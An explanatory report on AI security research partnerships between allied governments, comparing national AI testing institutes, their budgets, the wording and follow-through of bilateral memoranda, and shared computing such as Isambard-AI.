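# AI security research partnerships between allied governments and their co-funding by industry

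## What is a government AI security research partnership?

Australia and the United Kingdom have signed a memorandum of understanding that links their national institutes for testing artificial intelligence (AI). The Australian Government announced three aims: to share information on emerging AI capabilities and good ways to test them, to jointly research how to measure and manage the risks, and to support an international network of similar institutes. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, and the announcement does not include a budget.

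The memorandum is an example of a bilateral AI security research partnership, in which two governments agree to study the serious risks of advanced AI together. Governments have signed several since 2024, and the UK also has agreements with Canada, Germany and Norway. National institutes, which are public bodies that test and research AI models, do most of the work. Technology companies support research on the same risks, and when they and public bodies back the same programme, this is called co-funding. Most company support so far has come through national programmes and the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund run by a single body, with contributions from several governments, companies and charities. The bilateral agreements with Canada, Germany and Norway specify no budget.

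A partnership of this kind is much less binding than a treaty and easier to set up. A treaty binds its parties under international law and in many countries needs the legislature's approval. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of what governments or bodies intend to do together, and it normally creates no legal duty. Ministers can sign one quickly, as the Australian and British ministers did, and either side can later stop taking part without breaking the law.

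Two governments can also cooperate inside a larger group. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the Australian memorandum supports, is a forum where national institutes and similar public bodies compare their methods of testing AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US as its first members. A network suits work on common methods, but two governments that already trust each other can probably share sensitive findings more easily.

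A government's contract with a company is also different, because the company delivers a specified service for payment and each side can enforce the terms. A document's title does not always show which kind of arrangement it is. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that is neither a purchase nor a partnership between governments.

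"Allied" here describes states that already have defence, intelligence or treaty ties. The UK, US, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, along with New Zealand. Germany, France and Norway are in NATO with the UK, US and Canada. Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the US, and Singapore has a standing defence arrangement with the UK and Australia. These ties do not imply agreement about AI. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a compact on controlling AI in November 2027, while President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

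### What "AI security" covers

AI security is the study and reduction of serious harms from advanced AI, including cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of human control. Older documents often call this field AI safety. In computing, "AI security" can also mean protecting AI systems from hackers. The institutes do some work on that, but they focus mainly on the harm that AI systems could do or help people do.

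The UK institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 (Kyle, 2025, letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee). He explained his reasons most fully in a statement to Parliament ten days later (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). He wrote that the new name better reflected what the staff had always worked on: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that the institute's work did not cover freedom of speech or bias in AI systems, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias.

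Kyle therefore presented the change as a clearer label for existing work. That is mostly convincing, though he also added a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. Under the "security" label, the institute still covered more than harm by malicious people. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, when he said that some risks may come from the models themselves. Eight months later a government minister, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, still listed "risks from autonomous systems" beside cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse.

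The American body also dropped "safety" from its name. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Reporters disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes the centre's primary role as more or less the same, while Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a sharp departure from President Joe Biden's policy. The centre kept its core work of evaluating models and making voluntary agreements with their developers, but the US Department of Commerce also charged it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".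 That duty may concern allies considering new rules for American AI companies.

The centre has since changed its name again. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, whose current web page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes the task of resisting foreign regulation. The latest name probably comes from a September 2026 order in which Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

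### Why governments want their own knowledge

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models. The company that builds a model knows it best and also earns money from releasing it. A government without its own testers has to rely on what the company says the model can do. Kyle argued that governments needed a "deep and knowing understanding of this technology" to serve their citizens, and that the UK should test models from every country, whether or not they are openly available.

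Governments also hold knowledge that companies lack. Judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires weapons experts, and much of what they know is secret. The UK institute therefore works with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. NIST expects the US centre to coordinate with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and with the intelligence agencies, although the evaluations the centre itself leads are unclassified.

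An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute, for example, compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which are available only through their developers. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Such results matter to governments because they suggest how soon a dangerous ability will spread beyond the few companies that can restrict it.

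The US centre also assessed GLM-5.2, so two allied governments examined the same Chinese model. Governments could reasonably share this kind of work, or repeat it so that a second team can catch the first one's mistakes.

A government can test an open model without anyone's consent, but to test a closed model, especially an unreleased one, it needs model access. This is a company's permission to test its model, sometimes before release or with its safeguards removed. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that the UK institute was one of only a handful of organisations given access before release to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic. Its testers used that time to look for risks. The US centre also depends on voluntary agreements with developers, so governments that want independent knowledge of closed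 models need the cooperation of the companies they are checking.

They also compete with those firms for staff. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said people who can test models can easily earn more in the private sector. The UK institute has recruited comparatively well, with more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reid (2026) called it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*.

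### The national bodies

The table lists the main public body for this work in each of nine countries. The entries for Canada, Germany, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore describe the bodies as their governments set them up, so later reorganisations may have changed some details. A dash means there is no confirmed budget figure, not that the budget is zero.

| Country | Body | Founded | Host | Latest budget | Main task |
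|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | 2023 | Cabinet Office | £60m a year planned, plus £120m over an unstated period | Testing advanced models and researching safeguards |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | 2023 or 2024 (accounts differ) | Department of Commerce, within NIST | Up to $10m, fiscal 2026 | Voluntary testing agreements, security evaluations and standards |
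| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50m over five years, set in 2024 | Research on the risks of advanced AI |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | In formation when the UK memorandum was signed | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | — | Testing and sharing knowledge of AI risks |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security | 1991 | Federal Ministry of the Interior | — | Cybersecurity, including that of AI systems |
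| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI | 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | — | Coordinating existing public laboratories |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | — | Evaluation methods and guidance |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT, within a public research institute | — | Risk evaluation and policy research |
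| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with government backing | — | Research on testing and safer models |

These bodies vary in type. Germany's is a general cybersecurity agency, decades older than the others, and France's is a way of organising existing laboratories. The Canadian and American centres have both used the abbreviation CAISI, which can cause confusion in documents from 2025 and early 2026. Investing News Network dates the American centre's founding to November 2023, while FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* dates it to 2024.

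The UK institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until 2026, and its website still named that department after the move. In July 2026, the prime minister distributed DSIT's functions among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* places responsibility for the institute with the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. A second government announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, places it with the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two announcements are consistent because the new office contains the prime minister's own staff and the core of the Cabinet Office.

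Later events are consistent with the move. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new role for the institute's chief technology officer. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day.

The Associated Press put the American centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Other sources support the American figure. FedScoop reported $10 million for fiscal 2026 and for each of the two years before. Members of Congress gave the same figure in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), as part of $55 million for NIST's AI research. The sum is a maximum, since MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* gives it as "up to $10 million". A bill before the House would raise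 it to $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the need is closer to $100 million.

On the British side, DSIT (2025) planned £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations. At the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, £60 million is about $80 million. One-eighth of that is $10 million, so the ratio is correct for the budget planned in 2025.

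It leaves out the extra £120 million that ministers announced on 24 October 2026. Both CNA and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the sum without saying over how many years the institute would receive it. If ministers spread it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute would have about £100 million a year, some thirteen times the American centre's current allocation. CNA put Anthropic's operating expenses alone at more than $12 billion in the previous year, about 150 times the UK institute's planned annual budget. An institute that only tests models does not need a developer's budget, but the difference helps explain why governments seek help from allies and from the companies themselves.

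Companies often give that help in kind, as computing time, model credits (prepaid use of a company's AI models), model access or staff time instead of money. These contributions can be large. The UK government is putting £100 million into its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and counter biological threats. According to the official text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. The companies' contributions could nominally be worth twice the government's, but credits can pay only for the companies' own products, and the lab will still need money for salaries and equipment. The lab is a British national programme, separate from the UK's bilateral agreements.

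## What have allied governments promised each other?

Between February 2024 and November 2026, allied governments made at least thirteen bilateral agreements covering research on AI security. The UK took part in eight, and the US and Singapore in three each. Most are short, and they leave out much of what a research contract would settle, such as who pays and when the work ends.

None of the official texts or announcements sets a budget or a deadline for AI security research, so the table's last column covers only facilities, staff exchanges and reviews. A dash means the governments mentioned none of these.

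| Partners | Date | Signatories or responsible ministers | Legal form | AI security topics | Facility, staff exchanges or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–France | 29 February 2024 | Donelan, Retailleau | Partnership between the UK institute and Inria | Safe and responsible development of AI | — |
| US–UK | 1 April 2024 | Raimondo, Donelan | Memorandum of understanding | Shared testing methods, a joint test, technical research | Possible staff exchanges |
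| UK–Canada | 20 May 2024 | Donelan, Champagne | Joint ministerial statement | Testing, standards, protection of social systems | Access to British public computing; measures to ease staff exchanges |
| UK–Singapore | 6 November 2024 | Kyle, Teo | Memorandum of cooperation | Safer systems, testing frameworks, standards | — |
| EU–Singapore | 20 November 2024 | Viola, Leong | Administrative arrangement | Joint tests of general-purpose models, benchmarks, research | — |
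| Australia–Singapore | 16 December 2024 | Husic, Teo | Memorandum of understanding | Shared safety risks, testing, standards | Possible staff exchanges and shared infrastructure; optional review after two years |
| US–Japan | 28 October 2025 | Kratsios, Onoda | Memorandum of cooperation | Measurement, standards, understanding of advanced models | — |
| US–South Korea | 29 October 2025 | Kratsios, Bae | Memorandum of understanding | Measurement, standards | — |
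| UK–Australia | 25 May 2026 | Narayan, Charlton | Memorandum of understanding | New capabilities, cyber risks, testing | Possible staff exchanges |
| UK–Germany | Mid-2026 | Kendall, Wildberger | Joint statement | Evaluation, cybersecurity | — |
| France–Germany | 17 July 2026 | Joint council of ministers | Council conclusions | Shared practice between national institutes | — |
| UK–Canada (renewal) | 13 October 2026 | Narayan for the UK | Government announcement | Standards, sensitive information, evaluation | Possible staff exchanges |
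| UK–Norway | 12 November 2026 | Narayan, Micaelsen | Joint statement of intent | Testing, cybersecurity, risks of advanced AI | — |

Three other agreements from early 2026 touch on the subject but mainly concern other things. The US and Israel planned joint work on AI for healthcare, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In the *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026), reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library, they also promised to protect sensitive research, which means guarding technology rather than studying what AI models can do. Canada and Germany focused on computing capacity and skills, with AI that is safe by design as a possible later topic, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Canada-Germany Joint Declaration of Intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Canada and Norway mentioned AI safety in one line of a list about technology and trade.

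### The documents and their legal force

The earliest agreement in the table dates from February 2024, when the UK institute and Inria, France's national institute for research in digital science, became partners. The UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024) gives their aim as supporting the safe and responsible development of AI. The institute's own notice, UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes' collaboration*, adds only that they will advance AI safety research. Ministers announced £800,000 of joint funding the same day, but it was to help British and French researchers bid together for grants from programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, rather than to fund AI security.

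The US–UK memorandum is more specific. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, signed it five months after the first AI Safety Summit. Donelan described its contents in a statement to MPs, which a colleague repeated in the House of Lords (UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024)). The two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation, including methods and infrastructure, and to test at least one publicly accessible model together. They would also collaborate on technical research, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as laws and contracts allowed.

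Neither of these announcements sets out the agreement's legal force, but some later documents do. The UK and Norway declared that their statement "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". The statement, published by the Cabinet Office as *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, also makes cooperation subject to each side's "available resources", so either government could cut the work to save money without breaking its promise.

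The US and Japan made a similarly cautious agreement. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) creates no legal duties and commits neither side to spend anything. Either government can leave by giving written notice. If the two cannot agree on an end date, cooperation stops after 180 days.

Australia and Singapore wrote the most detailed rules. In the *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation on artificial intelligence between Australia and Singapore* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), each government agreed to pay its own costs unless the two arrange otherwise in writing. Each also promised to protect information the other marks as confidential and to settle disputes by negotiation rather than in court. Either can leave with six months' notice.

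The memorandum between Australia and Singapore is also the only agreement in the table that mentions co-funding. It lists "co-funding research programmes through new or existing mechanisms" among the forms that cooperation may take, but it does not mention money from companies or commit any from either government. None of these bilateral agreements comes with its own industry funding.

Australia and Singapore also assigned the work to particular ministries "or its successor", so that a government reorganisation would not leave the memorandum without a responsible ministry. The UK and Germany apparently took no such precaution. Their statement, reprinted in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, gives DSIT a leading role. The UK broke up DSIT in July 2026, probably only weeks after the statement. That left the UK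 institute in the Cabinet Office, while a new business and science department coordinates the agreement with Norway. Cooperation can continue, but a German or Norwegian official may have to deal with two British departments about one subject.

Ministers signed most of the agreements, but civil servants signed the one between the EU and Singapore. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2024) describes this arrangement, which was signed by the heads of a Singaporean ministry and of the European Commission's digital department. Despite its modest form, it covers more technical work than many ministerial statements. The two sides planned to jointly test general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and to work together on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers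 use to compare models.

Several governments made AI security a small part of a wider agreement. It is one of six areas in the UK–Norway statement, which also covers computing hardware and military AI. France and Germany gave it three sentences in the conclusions of their joint council of ministers, which also cover satellites, hydrogen and car emissions. Under those conclusions, the French institute and its German counterpart will share best practices and expertise (Franco-German Ministerial Council, 2026).

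### How firm is the wording?

By diplomatic convention, officials write "shall" in treaties and "will" in memoranda, so none of the verbs in these documents creates a legal duty, but they show how much each government was willing to promise.

The first UK–Canada agreement contains the firmest promise in the table. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two governments wrote that the UK institute "will share" its priority access to the AI Research Resource, the UK's public supercomputers for AI research. The Canadian institute was to use this access for the institutes' joint research. The promise specifies a giver, a recipient, a resource and a purpose, and leaves out only the amount of computing time and a start date. Anyone can therefore check later whether the UK kept it.

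Other promises in the same document are weaker. The governments "will put measures in place to facilitate" exchanges and secondments (temporary postings of staff to another organisation). Officials could keep this promise by simplifying the paperwork, even if no staff ever moved. The governments also said they were "working toward" a memorandum of understanding, which commits them only to pursuing one.

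"Intend to" describes a plan that a government may later drop. Canada and the UK used it for a research programme with the US on "systemic AI safety", the protection of the social systems in which people use AI. The US and UK used it for everything in their memorandum, but their plan to carry out "at least one joint testing exercise" is still easy to check because it specifies a number. The UK and Germany made a firmer but vaguer promise that they "will share best practice on AI evaluation". This may be less useful, because a single meeting might be enough to keep it.

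The weakest promise is in the UK–Norway statement, where the ministers "committed to explore collaboration in the following potential areas". Both governments would keep it even if officials discussed an idea and then rejected it. The AI security section is worded a little more strongly, mentioning sharing best practices and exchanging knowledge, but the opening wording still applies to the whole list.

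This wording doesn't show that the UK had lost interest, because Canada and Norway had used the same formula eight months earlier in the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026). The ministers agreed to explore a list of items, one of which itself begins with "exploring collaboration in frontier models". Both statements also close with a promise to "remain in regular contact". Norway is a partner in both, so the phrases probably come from Norwegian officials or from a template that both sides found convenient.

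Germany's agreements with the UK and France also share wording. In both, the governments promise to deepen "institutional cooperation" and to "build capability through exchanges of knowledge and expertise". Reusing a recent text saves time, but the wording may not reflect what the two institutes need from each other.

When the UK and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026, they put firm and weak commitments in the same sentence. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the governments "will expand the focus" of their technical cooperation. This includes a fairly firm commitment to "establishing regular exchanges" on new AI capabilities and testing methods, and a weaker one to "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". In 2024 they had promised measures to make staff exchanges easier, so their wording on this point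 became weaker.

Press announcements are often firmer than the agreements they describe. The summary line of the US Department of Commerce's 2024 press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, promises "expert personnel exchanges", but the text below mentions only "exploring" them. UK AISI went further on its website, writing that the same memorandum would "share model access and enable expert talent transfers". Donelan's list for Parliament does not include shared model access, and it leaves staff exchanges as something to explore.

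Other reported commitments also go beyond the official statements. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reports stronger cooperation on international standards, which the reprinted UK–Germany statement does not mention. Steidler's *Israel and America Up Their AI Collaboration* reports that an Israeli official, Erez Askar, said the partnership with the US would include joint AI laboratories in Israel, but the signed statement refers only to "joint platforms for basic and applied research".

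### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Cyber risk became much more prominent in later agreements. Neither Donelan's summary of the US–UK memorandum nor the 2024 UK–Canada statement singles out cyberattacks, but two years later the UK and Australia made them a main subject. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two countries' institutes will track how people could use advanced AI in cyberattacks and how it could strengthen defences. Germany and the UK also included cybersecurity in their work on evaluation, and the Norwegian statement involves both countries' national cybersecurity agencies.

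Test results probably explain part of this change. In April 2026 the UK institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said the evaluation had made many other countries "extremely interested" in working with the UK. She wanted to work with France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology that the US and China dominate. The UK–Australia memorandum followed within a month, and the UK–Germany statement soon afterwards.

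Standards were part of the agreements from the beginning, but Canada and the UK became more ambitious about them. In 2024 they promised to exchange information regularly about their separate work on standards. In 2026 they promised to help develop "interoperable" standards, which would let each country recognise security practices that follow the other's rules. Companies selling AI in both countries might then not have to prove the same thing twice.

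The US gave standards a different role. In October 2025 it signed technology agreements with Japan and South Korea on consecutive days. According to the White House's summary, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), these would "refocus" the US centre's partnerships with the Japanese and Korean institutes on standards and on metrology, the science of measurement. The full memorandum with Japan also includes a better understanding of advanced AI models, but the stated purpose of that understanding is "to drive continued AI adoption". The memorandum mentions a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem as a means of promoting innovation.

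The US chose bilateral agreements as a matter of policy. Kratsios, who signed both agreements, said in Japan that "we reject global governance of AI innovation", according to the American Institute of Physics. He wanted bilateral agreements to be the foundation instead. The UK has signed similar documents for almost the opposite reason, as it also wants a wider international agreement on controlling AI.

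Governments also began to address sensitive information more directly. The US–UK memorandum limited sharing to what laws and contracts permit, and Australia and Singapore added their confidentiality clause in December 2024. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, refers to frameworks for information sharing and intellectual property. By October 2026, Canada and the UK planned to send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, which suggests they expected to exchange findings they could not publish.

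The 2026 UK–Canada announcement leaves out two earlier parts of the partnership, shared computing and a planned three-way research programme with the US. Its promise to share lessons on "domestic resilience" overlaps with systemic AI safety but does not involve the US. Canada's institute was only a plan in May 2024 but was running by 2026, so it may have needed less British help.

### Which promises did governments keep?

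The US and UK kept their clearest promise. In November 2024 their institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release, going further than the memorandum, which had mentioned only a publicly available model.

They had also promised to develop similar partnerships with other countries, and the UK has clearly done so. Canada and the UK had committed to an international network of institutes, and both were founding members when it began six months later.

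The record is much less clear on whether the UK and Canada signed their promised memorandum. In its 2026 announcement, the Cabinet Office listed two earlier agreements on which the renewal builds, the partnership of May 2024 and a broader one on growth and innovation from 2025, but did not mention a memorandum on AI safety. It probably would have if the two governments had signed one. Its description of the partnership as "first signed in 2024" suggests that they may have, since the original was a joint statement that ministers "confirmed", published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada as the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. The Cabinet Office's wording was most likely loose, but it remains possible that the governments signed a memorandum and neither publicised it.

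Staff exchanges between the UK and Canada seem to have made little progress. The two governments promised measures in 2024, but in 2026 they promised to explore a regular programme, which suggests that the earlier measures had not produced one. Individual researchers may still have moved between the institutes. It is also unclear how much British computing time the Canadian institute received.

The partnership between the UK institute and Inria is almost impossible to judge because its published aims are so general. France and the UK also created a joint committee to review their wider scientific cooperation. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Joint declaration between France and UK for cooperation* (2024) provides for a meeting every two years, starting on 29 February 2024, so a second was due in 2026. However, the committee covers every field of science, so AI security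 is unlikely to get much of its time. A later agreement, described in the UK government's *Millions to benefit from sci-tech deal between UK and France*, brings together two of Europe's leading supercomputers, but its aims are to speed up scientific discovery and the use of AI, not to improve AI security.

Inria made a more concrete commitment in June 2026, when it signed an agreement with the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) to create a joint centre for secure and trustworthy AI. According to DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the partners planned to start setting up offices in both countries in July. The French and German governments mentioned DFKI and Inria's joint research in their July conclusions, but the paragraph on cooperation between their AI safety institutes does not mention a facility.

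The Office of the Federal Register's *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) dates the agreement between South Korea and the US to 29 October 2025, and Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* describes it as non-binding. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that Kratsios and the Korean science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, agreed on 19 February 2026 to form a working group to carry it out. MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026) lists AI alongside research security, telecommunications, biotechnology, quantum technologies, space and basic research, so the group's existence does not prove that the two AI institutes are doing more together.

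It is too early to judge the 2026 agreements, partly because Australia and Germany were still setting up their institutes when they made theirs with the UK.

### Are the agreements only symbolic?

There is a good case that these promises are mostly symbolic. Ministers get an announcement and a photograph, often during a summit or a state visit, without taking on any legal duty, budget or deadline. If two institutes already talk to each other, a promise to share best practice may change nothing. The UK government's announcements support this suspicion. In February 2024 it wrote that it had "already agreed" partnerships with the US institute and with Singapore, but it signed the US memorandum a month later and the Singaporean one in November. Either the earlier agreements were informal and worked well enough, or ministers were announcing partnerships before they had settled the terms.

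The usual defence of non-binding agreements is that they are quick to sign and easy to adapt, and the record supports both points. Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* reported on 9 June 2026 that Germany's National Security Council had decided to create a specialised AI institute. Until then, Germany had relied mainly on its general cybersecurity agency. The UK–Germany statement already includes the new institute as a partner. If DSIT still existed when the statement came out, that must have been within a few weeks of the decision. By the time a treaty came into force, the governments might have wanted to study different models and risks.

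Canada and the UK also changed their priorities after two years without asking either parliament to amend anything. This flexibility is useful because AI capabilities change so quickly, but it also lets a new government change a partnership's purpose as easily as its methods. The US did this when it redirected its work with Japan and South Korea towards standards and AI adoption. The Japanese institute had no legal right to insist on the earlier purpose.

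The vagueness of these agreements is a better reason to dismiss them than their lack of legal force, and governments could fix it without writing a treaty. The US and UK carried out more than the one joint test they had promised, even though their document had no legal force. Few of the 2026 agreements contain a promise that an outsider could check in the same way. Governments could specify how many models the institutes will test together, how many staff will move, or when the partners will publish their results. They could also set a date for reviewing the work. Australia and Singapore came closest to this with an optional review, which they may hold from 16 December 2026 to decide whether to continue, amend or end their memorandum.

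## What do the partners actually share?

Allied institutes have clearly shared test software and findings. The agreements also mention computing time and staff exchanges, but there is little evidence that the partners have shared much computing time or exchanged many staff.

### Computing time

Testing an advanced AI model takes many specialised chips, and experiments that involve training one can take far more. In May 2024 the UK institute offered to share its priority access to the AI Research Resource (AIRR) with the Canadian institute for their joint research. In The Logic's *Canada and U.K. are allies, not rivals, on AI*, Donelan justified pooling computing by saying that no government could match what companies like Meta spend on it. The UK had promised £1.7 billion for new supercomputers, while Canada's AI strategy included C$40 million for research computing.

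The AIRR is a national pool of supercomputers that gives researchers and smaller companies free computing time. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. It was the world's 11th most powerful supercomputer in November 2025 (University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*). The University of Cambridge runs Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel chips, and the newer Zenith, built with the chip company AMD. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reported that a £36 million upgrade would increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold, and Zenith probably came out of that upgrade.

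The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) puts the pool's total capacity at 21 AI exaflops, or 21 quintillion calculations per second, and the UK government planned to reach 420 by 2030. The total must now be higher than 21, since Zenith opened after that figure was published.

Priority access predates the offer to Canada. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* records that the government gave it in 2023 to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team that became the UK institute. Slides from STFC (2024), a British research council, list the institute's share of Isambard's capacity separately from the national schemes and the university's own share. Under the 2025 roadmap this became a "dedicated track", in which the government sets capacity aside for the institute and the institute decides how to use it. The roadmap does not give the size of the share, and the trade body techUK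 responded that the new allocation model needed more detail.

Canada needed the UK institute's help to get time on the AIRR because the public application routes are only for projects that take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. If that rule applies only to the public routes, the UK institute could presumably give the Canadian institute time from the dedicated share.

Sharing would then work much as it does for British users. Under the general procedure Alam (2026) describes in *AIRRPORT*, a researcher applies, an allocator assesses the project and awards hours, the computing centre runs its own checks, and the researcher logs in remotely with a digital certificate. The system records the time used. For a joint project, the UK institute would be the allocator and the Canadian researchers could stay in Canada. Alam reports that going from idea to access takes "days to weeks", and that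 the portal had handled about 900 projects and 2,000 users since July 2025. Projects with another organisation's sensitive data need further approvals from whoever controls the data, and the team was still building that part of the system in February 2026.

Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build, plus £75 million for five years of running costs, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. If every chip ran constantly for those five years, an hour on one chip would cost the lender about £1.26, and the 10,000 hours that UKRI offers to first-time users would cost about £12,600.

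A large project would displace more British work. The UK government's *AI open access call* offers up to 8 million hours on Isambard-AI, which is a sixth of the machine's yearly capacity and worth about £10 million at the same rate. Any hours the UK institute gave to Canada would also come out of its own share.

#### Did Canada receive any computing time?

The UK institute lends its share of Isambard-AI to outsiders. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a paper on training language models, the independent group Geodesic Research thanks the institute for access to the computer. No similar acknowledgement seems to exist for a joint project with the Canadian institute.

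The nearest published case is *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which used Isambard-AI and had some Canadian funding. The work, training a model on historical text, is unrelated to AI security, and the paper acknowledges neither institute. Canadian-funded researchers can evidently use the machine by working with British colleagues, without relying on the 2024 promise.

The institutes may have done joint work that they never published, especially on weapons or cyberattacks. Still, there are reasons to doubt that Canada used much time on Isambard-AI. The machine did not fully open until July 2025, fourteen months after the offer. By then, according to the British roadmap, Canada had committed billions of dollars to its own public computing, so it had less need to borrow Britain's.

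Canada's AI safety institute pledged $1 million to its British counterpart for joint research, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. It also backs the Alignment Project, as do companies including Amazon Web Services, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

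In early 2024 Canada and the UK signed a memorandum on AI computing in general, which is separate from the AI security promise. The UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* suggests climate research and biomedicine as subjects for joint projects. EPCC, the supercomputing centre in Edinburgh, later signed a follow-up agreement with the Digital Research Alliance of Canada. Any projects that result would not show that the two AI security institutes had shared anything.

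### The UK–France supercomputing partnership

France and the UK announced a computing partnership at a summit on 10 July 2025. It connects the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI with GENCI, France's national body for high-performance computing. UKTN's *UK and France sign supercomputing partnership* (2025) links the partnership to a British plan for reciprocal computing agreements with other countries.

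The partners planned to share mostly expertise. The University of Bristol's *UK-France Summit* lists joint training, scientific seminars, hackathons, student and researcher exchanges, and shared monitoring of new AI hardware. The partners also planned to assess distributed learning, in which computers in different places train one model together. This is the closest the announcement comes to a plan for linking the partners' computers. The listed research fields include AI security and safety, materials science, medicine and energy.

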